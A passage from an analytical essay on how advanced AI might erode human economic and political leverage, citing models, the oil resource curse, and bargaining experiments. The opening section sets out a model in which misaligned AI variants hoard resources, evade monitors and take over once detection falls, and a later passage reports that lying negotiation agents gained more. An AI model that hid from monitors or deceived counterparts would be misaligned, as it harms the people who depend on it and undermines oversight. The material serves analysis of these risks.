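The two kinds grow equally fast when a third of the AI population is misaligned. Below this tipping point misaligned variants die out, and above it they take over. The formula is

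tipping point = 1 − share left to humans ÷ (penalty × initial chance of detection)

In this example, the tipping point is 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.45 = 1/3. If aligned variants left humans only a hundredth of their resources, it would rise to about 98 per cent, because misaligned variants would gain little by being selfish. An aligned population would therefore be more stable if human needs took fewer resources to meet. If monitors deleted every misaligned variant they caught, instead of taking half of its resources, the original tipping point would rise from one third to two thirds. With the original penalty, a single misaligned variant could start to spread if the initial chance of detection fell below 0.6. Mohseni recommends using monitors from outside the AI population, so that detection would not fall as misaligned variants spread, though it could still fall if the variants became better at hiding.

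Mohseni also added selection to his hypothetical path from dependent to independent AI. He started with a population in which 80 per cent of variants were very well aligned and 1 per cent had no alignment, and he made detection harder as capability rose. Without selection, the average human payoff fell below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way along the path. This happened 68 per cent of the way along with slow selection and 29 per cent with fast selection.

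A single generous AI might not be enough to prevent this. If several AIs cared about people to different degrees, each would prefer that the others provide for people, so the most caring AIs would give resources away while the less caring ones kept theirs and grew. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares too little, the share that humans receive eventually falls to the minimum they need to be as well off as before AI, or below it. The proof again assumes that each AI grows in proportion to what it keeps.

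### Natural selection or domestication

Dan Hendrycks and two of his critics disagree mainly about whether AI systems would grow in this way. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies would favour AI systems that act selfishly and gain power. The systems vary, later versions inherit features from earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others, which is enough for evolution by natural selection even if no developer wants a selfish AI.

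The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI development is more like domestication. Wild animals evolved to compete for themselves, but breeders selected dogs partly for docility. Developers can likewise select AI systems that are obedient and not aggressive, even in a ruthless market, because customers want them. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could become very dangerous if it went feral, meaning it reproduced and competed without human supervision.

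Natural selection doesn't have to produce selfish AI. Under today's arrangements, an AI that secretly kept computing power for itself would spread only if a developer or customer chose to keep using it. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) reviews mutualisms in nature, such as those between legumes and rhizobia, and finds many poor partners but very little evidence that they benefit from being poor partners. This weakens the analogy behind Mohseni's assumption that variants which keep more for themselves will spread.

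But domestication protects people only if the breeder can recognise the right traits and wants to select for them. Legumes can't reliably keep poor bacteria out, so they penalise nodules that supply too little nitrogen. If good and bad strains share a nodule, the bad ones may escape much of the penalty. Developers could face a similar problem if they could judge only the combined work of many AI systems. *From friend to foe and back*, a mathematical model of two species evolving together, suggests that cooperation could then break down suddenly. In the model, a stable mutualism can collapse into exploitation even when the resources needed to tell good partners from bad ones rise gradually.

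Breeders also select animals for their own benefit. A company could breed perfectly obedient AI systems and replace its workers with them. Domestication would then have succeeded, but it would have protected only the owners. Boudry and Friederich's argument is therefore more convincing against the risk that an AI seizes power for itself than against the risk that humans gradually lose influence.

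### Property, votes and foresight

Many people own property, which horses never did. In 1915 horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres, but because they owned none of that land, farmers could put it to another use as soon as tractors made that more profitable. If the horses had owned the land, they could have lived on the rent. People who own land or shares could similarly live on the income from them when AI replaces their work. People who own neither are closer to the horses' position, unless someone shares that income with them.

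Horses also depended on humans to defend their interests. The Horse Association of America campaigned against tractors in the 1920s, arguing that they bankrupted farmers by making them buy power and fuel they had once produced themselves. This argument was about the welfare of farmers, who kept buying tractors. People can vote for their own interests, and workers replaced by AI could make up most of the voters in a democracy.

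Unlike bacteria that help a plant become independent of them, people can also see the change coming, and they can restrict AI or demand a share of its profits while it still depends on them. But foresight is useful only if they act together. An American farmer in 1930 could foresee a future without workhorses and still buy a tractor, because keeping his own horses would have cost him money and wouldn't have saved other farmers' horses. The firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* face the same problem.

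## Evidence from states that do not need their citizens

A vote protects people only while their government holds elections and accepts the results. One explanation for why governments do this is that they need their citizens. A ruler who depends on people for taxes, work and military service has to bargain with them, because they can withhold all three. If AI supplied the revenue, work and military force instead, the ruler would have less reason to bargain. No state has yet replaced its citizens with machines, but some governments get most of their revenue from oil, and political scientists have studied for decades whether this makes them less democratic.

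### What governments need from people

Most governments rely largely on taxes from people's work, which gives them a financial reason to build schools and keep people healthy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reason would weaken if AI did most of the work, because much of the tax would then come from AI and its profits.

Governments also need police and soldiers, who have families and neighbours. If a government does too much harm to their communities, they may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. These risks limit what even dictators can do. Autonomous weapons might never refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government find the organisers of a protest before it began.

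Even the law depends on people, since officials and judges use their own judgement in applying it. If AI drafted laws and decided cases, people would have less room to use that judgement, and the law could become too complicated for anyone to use without an AI's help.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI partly because it could run public services more cheaply. In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to work out which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. In the harsher one, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance or a threat.

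They make a good case that governments would need people less. Their prediction that governments would then treat people worse also depends on the historical claim that people gained many of their rights because states needed them.

### Armies, revolts and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues take this claim partly from Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for money, labour and soldiers. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, went further in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, arguing that democracy spread because countries that educated their people and gave them political power built better armies and richer economies than their rivals.

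Some people have also lost status when an army stopped needing them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, mentions Japan's samurai, whose place in society collapsed after the Meiji Restoration of 1868. They were still superb swordsmen, but conscripted peasants with rifles could now defeat them.

Military and economic competition explains why a state would want healthy, educated citizens better than it explains why a state would let them vote. In the 1880s, for example, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance to win over workers, but he did not give them more power, and he banned the socialist party that many of them supported.

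Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed an answer in 2000, in a model where the rich fear revolution. Suppose workers could revolt this year but probably not in the following nine, and a revolt would be worth 40 to them. The rich offer to pay them 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. Workers have good reason to refuse, because the rich could stop paying once the danger passed, leaving the workers with only 10. Giving workers the vote makes the offer believable, because they can keep setting taxes after they lose the ability to revolt.

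*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which builds on this model, cites a test of it by Aidt and Jensen. They found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when there were signs of a threat of revolution. This supports the model, but it can't show that fear of revolution was the only reason, and ideas about equality were also spreading across Europe at the time.

If fear of revolt won people the vote, they would not automatically lose their leverage when they lost their jobs. An unemployed person can't strike but can still join a revolt. Automating the police and the army would then be more dangerous than automating jobs, because it could make revolts hopeless. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, by contrast, von Knebel (2026) finds that the large-scale automation of labour, with the inequality it could bring, is the greatest threat to democracies, and that automated armies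 and cheaper repression add to it.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI to income from oil. Countries rich in natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a government with oil can pay its bills without taxing its people, so it gains little by making them more productive. Political scientists call such a government a rentier state.

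According to *The Intelligence Curse*, powerful organisations look after people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power. AI that could replace workers would remove the first reason. In the essay's example, most parents would probably still want a human teacher for their children, but a government that earned nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools. This is also a problem for Imas's argument that people will keep paying for human services, because many of those services depend on public money or on customers who have wages to spend.

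Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to staff the army and the civil service. AI would keep improving and could eventually do those jobs too. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a similar share from AI companies as a sign that the curse had begun.

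The comparison is imperfect because AI may not fit the usual definition of a rentier state, in which foreigners pay for the resource, the money goes straight to the government, and only a few people are involved in producing it. AI might well meet the last condition, but AI companies can be private, sell mostly to customers at home and face competitors who force their prices down. Their government would have to tax them to get any of the money, and it might then become less dependent on its citizens and more dependent on a few companies.

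### Does oil make countries less democratic?

The political scientist Michael Ross ran an early statistical test of the claim in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its fuel exports as a share of the economy. He then checked whether countries with a larger share had lower democracy scores five years later, after allowing for income, earlier score, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

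A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower because of that reliance. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many more people and usually brings less money directly to the government.

The effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross considered a hypothetical country of 20 million people that discovered an oil field producing $10 billion a year. If its income per person was $800 before the discovery, its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points over five years. If it was $8,000, the score would fall by only 0.16 points.

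Ross also tested possible reasons for oil's effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue from ordinary taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Allowing for military spending, his measure of repression, reduced it by 6 per cent. Taxation and repression, at least as Ross measured them, explain only a small part of the link. His measure of ordinary taxes also includes taxes on company profits, so we cannot tell from his results whether a government funded by taxes on AI companies would behave like one funded by oil.

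A more serious problem is that oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. One way to deal with this is to compare each country only with itself over time. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, centred their study on this objection. They collected data going back to 1800, compared each country with itself over time, and found no sign that oil or minerals kept countries undemocratic. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically from their resources or been unaffected.

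Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world took over their countries' oil industries. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the others did so five times as often.

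They found the same change around 1980 when they compared each country only with itself over time. They also criticised Haber and Menaldo's study of the 53 countries for having no comparison group. Many oil countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy.

The evidence now supports a narrower claim than the one Ross tested in 2001. Since about 1980, oil income has helped authoritarian governments stay in power. This does not show that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. The timing also suggests that oil's effect depends on who receives the money, since oil seems to have had little effect on democracy while foreign companies kept most of the profits. The political effects of AI may likewise depend on whether its profits go to governments, a few companies or the public.

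### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its government has invested its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press, long before it found oil. The essay also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

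This is reassuring for today's democracies, because it suggests that voters who already control their government can keep control of a large new source of income. But Norway has always needed its people. According to Ross's figures, fuel exports were equal to about 13 per cent of its economy in 1995, compared with 46 per cent in Kuwait, and most of the government's revenue still comes from other sources. Norway's experience therefore does not show whether a democracy can survive when its citizens' work is no longer worth taxing.

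The danger from AI may be greater than the record of the other oil states suggests, because even the most oil-dependent dictatorship needs some engineers, soldiers and police officers, who could refuse to cooperate.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the wealth, most people remained extremely poor, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

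Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share their oil wealth when they face a serious threat of revolt. This again suggests that people can have leverage without being economically useful. The people of Oman became far healthier without gaining control of the government, which resembles the ending in which humans are kept on terms they do not set.

Drago and Laine doubt that this kind of leverage would survive advanced AI. A ruler who has bought off a revolt can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make a revolt almost impossible to organise or win. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

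### When owners would prefer repression

Oil can't show what would happen in an economy where machines did nearly everything, but economists have begun to build models of one. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, divide society into workers, who live on wages, and capitalists, who own the machines. If enough workers join a revolt, they seize the capital. Automation makes a revolt more likely because workers have less to lose and more to gain. In the simplest version of the model:

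chance that the government survives = workers' total income ÷ (β × owners' total income)

Here β is the strength of the threat of revolt. If β is 2, and workers earn 60 and owners 40, the government has a 75 per cent chance of surviving. If automation changes the split to 50 and 50, the chance falls to 50 per cent.

Suppose first that the government serves only the owners and that its only tool is a limit on automation. The owners' expected income is their earnings times the chance of keeping them. If workers earn 60 and owners earn 40, that is 40 × 0.75 = 30, which is also the workers' income divided by β. The two amounts are equal for any split, so the government would serve the owners best by choosing the level of automation that maximizes workers' income. Without a limit, companies would automate more than that, because each one ignores its own small effect on the risk of revolt. Rulers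 have occasionally acted on similar reasoning. The Roman emperor Vespasian is said to have rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it, so that the poor would keep their work.

The government can also tax incomes to pay for public services, which workers would lose if they revolted, or it can pay for repression. As automation advances, preventing revolt with public services requires higher taxes, while repression always costs the same share of output. Suppose repression costs 20 per cent of output and fails 5 per cent of the time. In an almost fully automated economy, owners could then expect to keep 76 per cent of output (0.95 × 0.80). If they relied on public services instead, their best tax rate would be close to 50 per cent, so they could expect to keep at most half.

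Acemoglu and colleagues show that the government eventually chooses repression unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. In one of their illustrations, it does so even though repression costs 65 per cent of output. Inventing new tasks for workers doesn't change the result.

They then consider a country that starts as a democracy, where workers vote for the highest tax the government can collect. Owners would support a coup if repression let them keep more than democracy did. With the same figures as before and almost complete automation, they would support one if the tax rate was above 24 per cent. If repression cost 5 per cent of output instead of 20, the threshold would fall to about 10 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI could make repression cheaper.

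Duvenaud gives another reason governments might become more repressive. He thinks they can tolerate protests today partly because most people have jobs and can't spend every day blocking roads. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing else to do, a government might decide that it could no longer tolerate free protest. It would also have less reason to let people move freely, because it would no longer need them to get to work. In both accounts, governments take away freedom because people without work have become more threatening, rather than powerless.

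The model leaves out much of what might protect a democracy. Workers in the model own no capital, so they don't share in the profits of automation. Capital owners can all agree to overthrow the government, and the coup never fails. Real coups need soldiers, and courts or officials may resist them. Governments have also responded to similar threats in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how Mexico used repression when miners feared losing their jobs to machines, while American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

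A democracy that survived could also choose its own level of automation. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Roy and Saha in which workers with different skills vote on both automation and redistribution. Depending on how productive automation is and how skills are distributed, the workers choose either as much automation as possible with redistribution, or moderate automation without it. The two models reach different outcomes mainly because Roy and Saha assume that the vote continues to count, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues allow the owners to abolish it.

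## Experiments in which unequal agents trade and choose partners

In Mohseni's model, people can lose out even to an AI that still needs them, because the AI drives a harder bargain. The model assumes that bargaining power grows with capability. Researchers can test that assumption on a small scale by giving one side of a trade a better negotiator and changing nothing else. They can also let people choose between human and AI partners to see whether a preference for humans makes up for a difference in ability.

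### A week of trading at Anthropic

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell their personal belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), each employee got $100 to spend and told an AI model, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the actual goods.

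Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, only one of which counted, and did not tell the employees how the copies differed. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The same people offered the same items in every copy, so Anthropic could compare the prices an item sold for when a stronger or weaker model handled it.

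Employees represented by Opus closed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 12 to 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

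The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results under Opus and 11 preferred their results under Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are also too few to reliably detect a real preference of that size, so the fairness ratings are better evidence. The ratings are more striking because the survey showed employees the results of all four markets. The owner of the bike could have compared the two prices, whereas in an ordinary market she would have seen only one.

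People who can't tell they are getting worse terms have little reason to object. This matters for Jedlička's argument that people may become alarmed and resist while they still have leverage.

The experiment was small, and the participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap things with colleagues. The agents also chose which deals to pursue, so Opus may have done better partly by finding better opportunities. Every agent worked for an employee, so the difference between the models moved a few dollars from some employees to others, not from people to an AI.

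### When the stronger model gets less

Opus and Haiku come from the same company, whereas *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models bargained with one another 9,840 times over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The buyer and seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed.

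The result with two OpenAI models was similar to the result with Anthropic's models. GPT-5.2 kept about 65 per cent of the joint gain when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which kept only 48 per cent when it sold to GPT-5.2. The stronger model did better partly by holding out longer.

Capability was a much poorer guide to who would gain when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent of the gain when it sold to the best models of the other two companies. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48 per cent as a seller and 67 per cent as a buyer. Overall, the company that made a model was a more reliable predictor of who would gain than the model's capability rank. Liang and Xu suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could not identify which ones, and they did not test any of Anthropic's models.

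The instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told each agent how much a delay would reduce the value of each side's profit. A profit one round later was worth 90 per cent as much as a profit now to a patient agent, and 40 per cent as much to a very impatient one. In matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67 per cent of the gain when the seller was the impatient side and about 26 per cent when the buyer was. Muthoo described the same advantage of patience among people, but a firm can give it to an AI agent by changing one number.

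It is unclear how much a firm could gain this way in practice. In the experiment each agent knew the other's true patience, while a real opponent might not believe an agent that claimed to be patient. The factors Liang and Xu varied explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in how agents split the gain, though patience accounted for nine-tenths of that. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices. Perhaps such an instruction mainly changes an agent's tone, whereas a stated cost of delay changes what it is trying to achieve.

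More capable models did avoid bad mistakes much more often. The prompts told every agent to refuse any contract that would lose money. The best models obeyed whenever they played against themselves, and in all but three of their 1,440 negotiations with one another. But in 19 per cent of the negotiations between the weakest models, an agent accepted a loss. Unlike the residents in the town example, who took a poor deal because refusing would have been worse, some of these agents took deals that were worse than refusing, usually because they had overestimated what the goods would earn. A voluntary deal is therefore sure to be better than no deal only if whoever accepts it can work out what it is worth to them.

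### Models that ignored their own position

A strong bargaining position helps only those who use it, and *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that some models did not. In its game, a seller would accept $225,000 or more for a house and a buyer would pay up to $235,000. People who had played the game in an earlier study typically settled on $230,000, the equal split that Nash's theory predicts. Two of the four models tested typically settled on $225,000 when playing against themselves, which gave the buyer the whole gain.

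Shah and colleagues then rewrote the instructions to make one side stronger or weaker. A strong seller had plenty of interest from buyers and no need to hurry. A weak seller had to get rid of the house in a recession, and a weak buyer had small children, an impatient wife and no other house to consider. The models mostly failed to respond sensibly to these changes. One model sold the house for $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak, and another sold it for $225,000 in every version. A third got a better price for the weak seller than for the strong one.

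This offers limited reassurance about Mohseni's AI, which hurts people by exploiting their weak position, because all four models were small OpenAI models that played only against copies of themselves. The new instructions also left the lowest and highest acceptable prices unchanged, so treating every version alike made sense for a model that used only the numbers.

The larger and mostly newer models that Liang and Xu tested did respond to their position, although less than theory predicts. When the advantage of patience moved from the seller to the buyer, the buyer's share should have risen from about 13 to 91 per cent, but it rose from 40 to 71 per cent. Models can also be easy opponents in other ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), where people and language models played the same trading game, the models bargained cautiously and accepted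 most offers. These limits don't look permanent, because a company that wanted its agents to press an advantage could train them to do it.

### The cost of looking like an AI

A skilled negotiator may still do badly if others don't want to deal with it. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured this with 2,234 people, who played in groups of three. Each group could divide 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a division that left the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human. Any difference between the results of players labelled human and players labelled AI therefore had to come from the label.

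In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less, or £0.73 a round compared with £0.88. They were in the final agreement slightly less often (83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2), but this explained only 29 per cent of the gap. The other 71 per cent came from getting worse terms when they were included. The difference began with the first offer, when players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. Players labelled AI, who could not see their own label, made a similar distinction.

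The gap was about the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent (£0.16) or as acting for a person (£0.15). Someone who sends an AI to bargain for her may therefore end up with less money because other people dislike the AI.

Other experiments had similar results. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes one in which 3,552 people played classic economic games and showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that their opponent was a language model. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reversed Godazgar's design. Their 30 participants always played against the same AI model, but believed at different times that it was a person, a simple program or a language model. These beliefs affected how they cooperated.

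An 18 per cent penalty is at least as large as Opus's price advantage over Haiku. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from very different games, but it suggests that a preference for humans could cancel a moderate advantage in skill. This could not happen in Anthropic's market, where every negotiator was an AI.

### Learning to choose the bots

In Godazgar's game, the penalty did not shrink over ten rounds. The players had nothing to learn, because the partners labelled "AI" and "human" were all people. The result was different in an experiment with real AI partners that were better than the human ones.

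Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, recruited 975 people for a game of trust. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points could ask two candidates a question, then either keep the points or invest them in one candidate. The investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to give back. In groups that mixed humans and bots, half of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bots received the rules and a personality but no strategy. In the first study, the bots gave back 19 points on average and the humans 11.

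When selectors could not see which candidates were bots, they chose humans 45 per cent of the time and bots 41 per cent. They could have done much better by always choosing the candidate who wrote the longer reply, who was a bot in 95 per cent of the rounds that included one. Selectors mistakenly attributed the bots' generosity to humans and the humans' meanness to bots.

In a second study, some selectors were told which candidates were bots. In the first two rounds, these selectors chose humans 53 per cent of the time and bots 36 per cent, although they did not expect the bots to give back less. By the second half of the game, they chose bots 54 per cent of the time and humans 39 per cent. The labels lowered the bots' chances of being chosen at first but later raised them, because selectors could see which kind of partner returned more.

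As selectors turned to the bots, the human candidates gave back even less instead of becoming more generous, which kept their earnings up for a while. In a third study with 18 rounds instead of 10, they earned significantly less in the second half. No bot had threatened them or taken anything from them. Their position was something like that of the town's residents, who became poorer because the AI companies had outbid them.

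The two experiments suggest that a preference for humans lasts while AI partners are no better than people, and fades once people see that the AI is better. Restrepo similarly doubts that parents would refuse a much better AI doctor. The preference may also depend on the task. *A race to belief* (2025) found that people favoured information from AI on factual matters and from humans on social ones. Human work may keep its value longer in the "relational" jobs that Imas describes than in accountancy.

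The bots were generous because their developers had trained them to be agreeable. Five other leading models behaved similarly, but Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues warn that agents trained for other purposes may not. For example, a seller's agent could be generous only until its customers stopped considering other sellers.

### What AI systems choose

A preference for humans protects people only where people do the choosing, so if AI agents choose the suppliers, the agents' preferences matter instead. Laurito, Davis, Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested language models' preferences with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by a language model, and five models had to recommend one or the other.

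The table shows how often AI models and people chose the item that GPT-4 had described.

| Item | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

If GPT-4 had simply written better descriptions, people should have preferred them as often as the models did. But this comparison is weak because it relies on only 13 research assistants and because the gap between people and models depended on the text. People and models chose the film summaries about equally often when the older GPT-3.5 wrote them. The models in the study are also old now.

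A person can get the same advantage by having an AI write her advertisement, so the bias would first hurt people who can't or won't pay for such help. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of this help a "gate tax". They think the bias could gradually push people out of the economy if independent AI agents came to do much of the buying and selling. The bias would then make Critch and Russell's "production web", in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another, more likely.

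Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the study's 21,828 valid choices to test whether each model favours its own writing. The reanalysis confirmed the main result, but a model chose its own text only about 2 percentage points more often than its general tastes and the text's general appeal would predict. That difference could be due to chance, and the data would very probably have revealed a difference of 5 points. The models liked AI prose in general but showed no clear preference for their own. This is mildly good news for people who hope that AI systems will compete for human help, since systems loyal to their own kind might not, but choices between two advertisements are weak evidence about whether AI systems would form a cartel.

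Models' willingness to go along with a majority can also depend on who is in it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with the majority 13.3 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 17.4 per cent of the time when it consisted of other AI systems and the contrast was with humans. The effect is much smaller than in people. The paper cites a 1990 experiment in which belonging to the same group as the majority raised people's conformity from 32 to 58 per cent.

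### GPT-5 against business students

Few of these experiments directly test an AI's bargaining skill against a person's. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against students who had just finished a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In one exercise, the students sold a property to OpenAI's GPT-5, negotiating only the price. Over 68 negotiations, GPT-5 took on average 60 per cent of the gain and the students 40.

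In the second exercise, the two sides negotiated several terms of a job offer, so each could concede on the terms it cared about less. GPT-5 averaged 46 per cent over 40 negotiations and the students 54 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, either the wider range of terms or the extra coaching the students had received for this exercise could explain it. GPT-5 had a clear advantage over trained people only in plain haggling, though stronger models have appeared since.

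Honest agents may also be at a disadvantage. When Zhu and colleagues had AI models negotiate with one another, those that lied more than their opponents, as judged by other AI models, tended to get slightly larger shares. Customers who reward whichever agent gets the best price could therefore be rewarding dishonesty.

GPT-5 was only playing a role that Zhu and colleagues had given it, with values they had specified. In the other experiments, the agents bargained for employees, invented firms or points in a game, and none pursued its own goals against people. A failed deal also left both sides with what they would have had anyway, whereas Mohseni's AI is dangerous because it can make people worse off after they refuse. Project Deal came closest to having an AI trade for itself, when an employee told her agent to buy itself a present for less than $5. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong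 balls, which Anthropic now keeps in the office for it.

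## Experiments on whether a human still adds to what an AI can do

In the bargaining experiments, people and AI agents were rivals, or the people stayed out of the negotiation altogether. But many people now work with an AI on the same task, as the accountant did when she checked the bookkeeping software. Her usefulness in that job depends on her added value:

added value = result of human and AI together − result of the AI alone

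Most experiments compare people who use AI with people who don't. This shows whether AI improves a person's work, but not whether the person adds anything to what the AI can do alone. For example, a beginner who copies every move from a strong chess program plays far better than before but adds nothing to the program's play.

### How added value can rise and then fall

Suppose a clerk checks an AI's decisions on insurance claims. She corrects half of its mistakes but overrules 5 per cent of its correct decisions. The AI's first version gives reasons so muddled that she can check only 20 claims a day. Later versions explain their decisions well enough for her to check 100.

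| Version | AI's accuracy alone | Claims checked a day | Mistakes corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20 | 4 | 0.6 | +3.4 |
| 2 | 80% | 100 | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 3 | 90% | 100 | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 95% | 100 | 2.5 | 4.75 | −2.25 |

Her added value rises at first because she can check five times as many claims. It then falls because a better AI leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. She helps only while

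share of mistakes corrected × AI's error rate > share of correct decisions spoiled × AI's accuracy

With these figures, she stops helping once the AI is right about 91 per cent of the time. In practice she would probably stop helping sooner, because a better AI's mistakes tend to be harder to spot. Higher stakes could preserve the accountant's value, but they couldn't turn the clerk's loss into a gain, because each spoiled decision would also do more harm.

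The clerk could always avoid the loss by accepting every decision the AI makes. A negative added value therefore shows that people are bad at telling when to overrule the AI, though they may still have information the AI lacks.

### Human–computer teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of teams that combine humans and computers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but for about a decade afterwards a person could still improve on a computer's play. From 1998 to 2002, some of the world's best players competed with computer help in León, Spain. Eight larger "freestyle" tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008, and players in them could use computers however they liked.

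In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the teams in those eight tournaments with computers playing alone in the same years. He used Stockfish 4, a program from 2013, to judge the moves in about 850 performances of each kind. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice. But their average error was slightly larger than the computers', largely because one set of computer matches, played with more thinking time, contained very few serious errors. The teams' advantage was probably real, but it was less clear-cut than the common claim that a human and a computer together beat any computer.

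It is also unclear exactly when the advantage ended, though it was some time between 2008 and the early 2020s. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big …* reports the economist Tyler Cowen's view that in 2008 a human-computer team was generally better than a computer alone over a 90-minute game, but that this was becoming less true. In February 2024, Cowen's blog described the engines as having been too strong for human help "for years" (Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024)). The evidence is mostly the judgement of people who follow chess, because the main series of freestyle tournaments had stopped.

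The blog also says that the people on these teams usually chose which program to trust when two disagreed, rather than adding their own chess judgement. Stronger engines made this pointless for a while. The choice mattered again when engines appeared that worked on different principles, but by then a program was making it. This is a small example of what Korinek and Suh expect from advanced AI, which could take over new tasks as soon as they appear.

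However, people may have unusually little to add in chess. The rules never change, a computer can practise against itself millions of times, and the players' goal is already known.

### What happens on average

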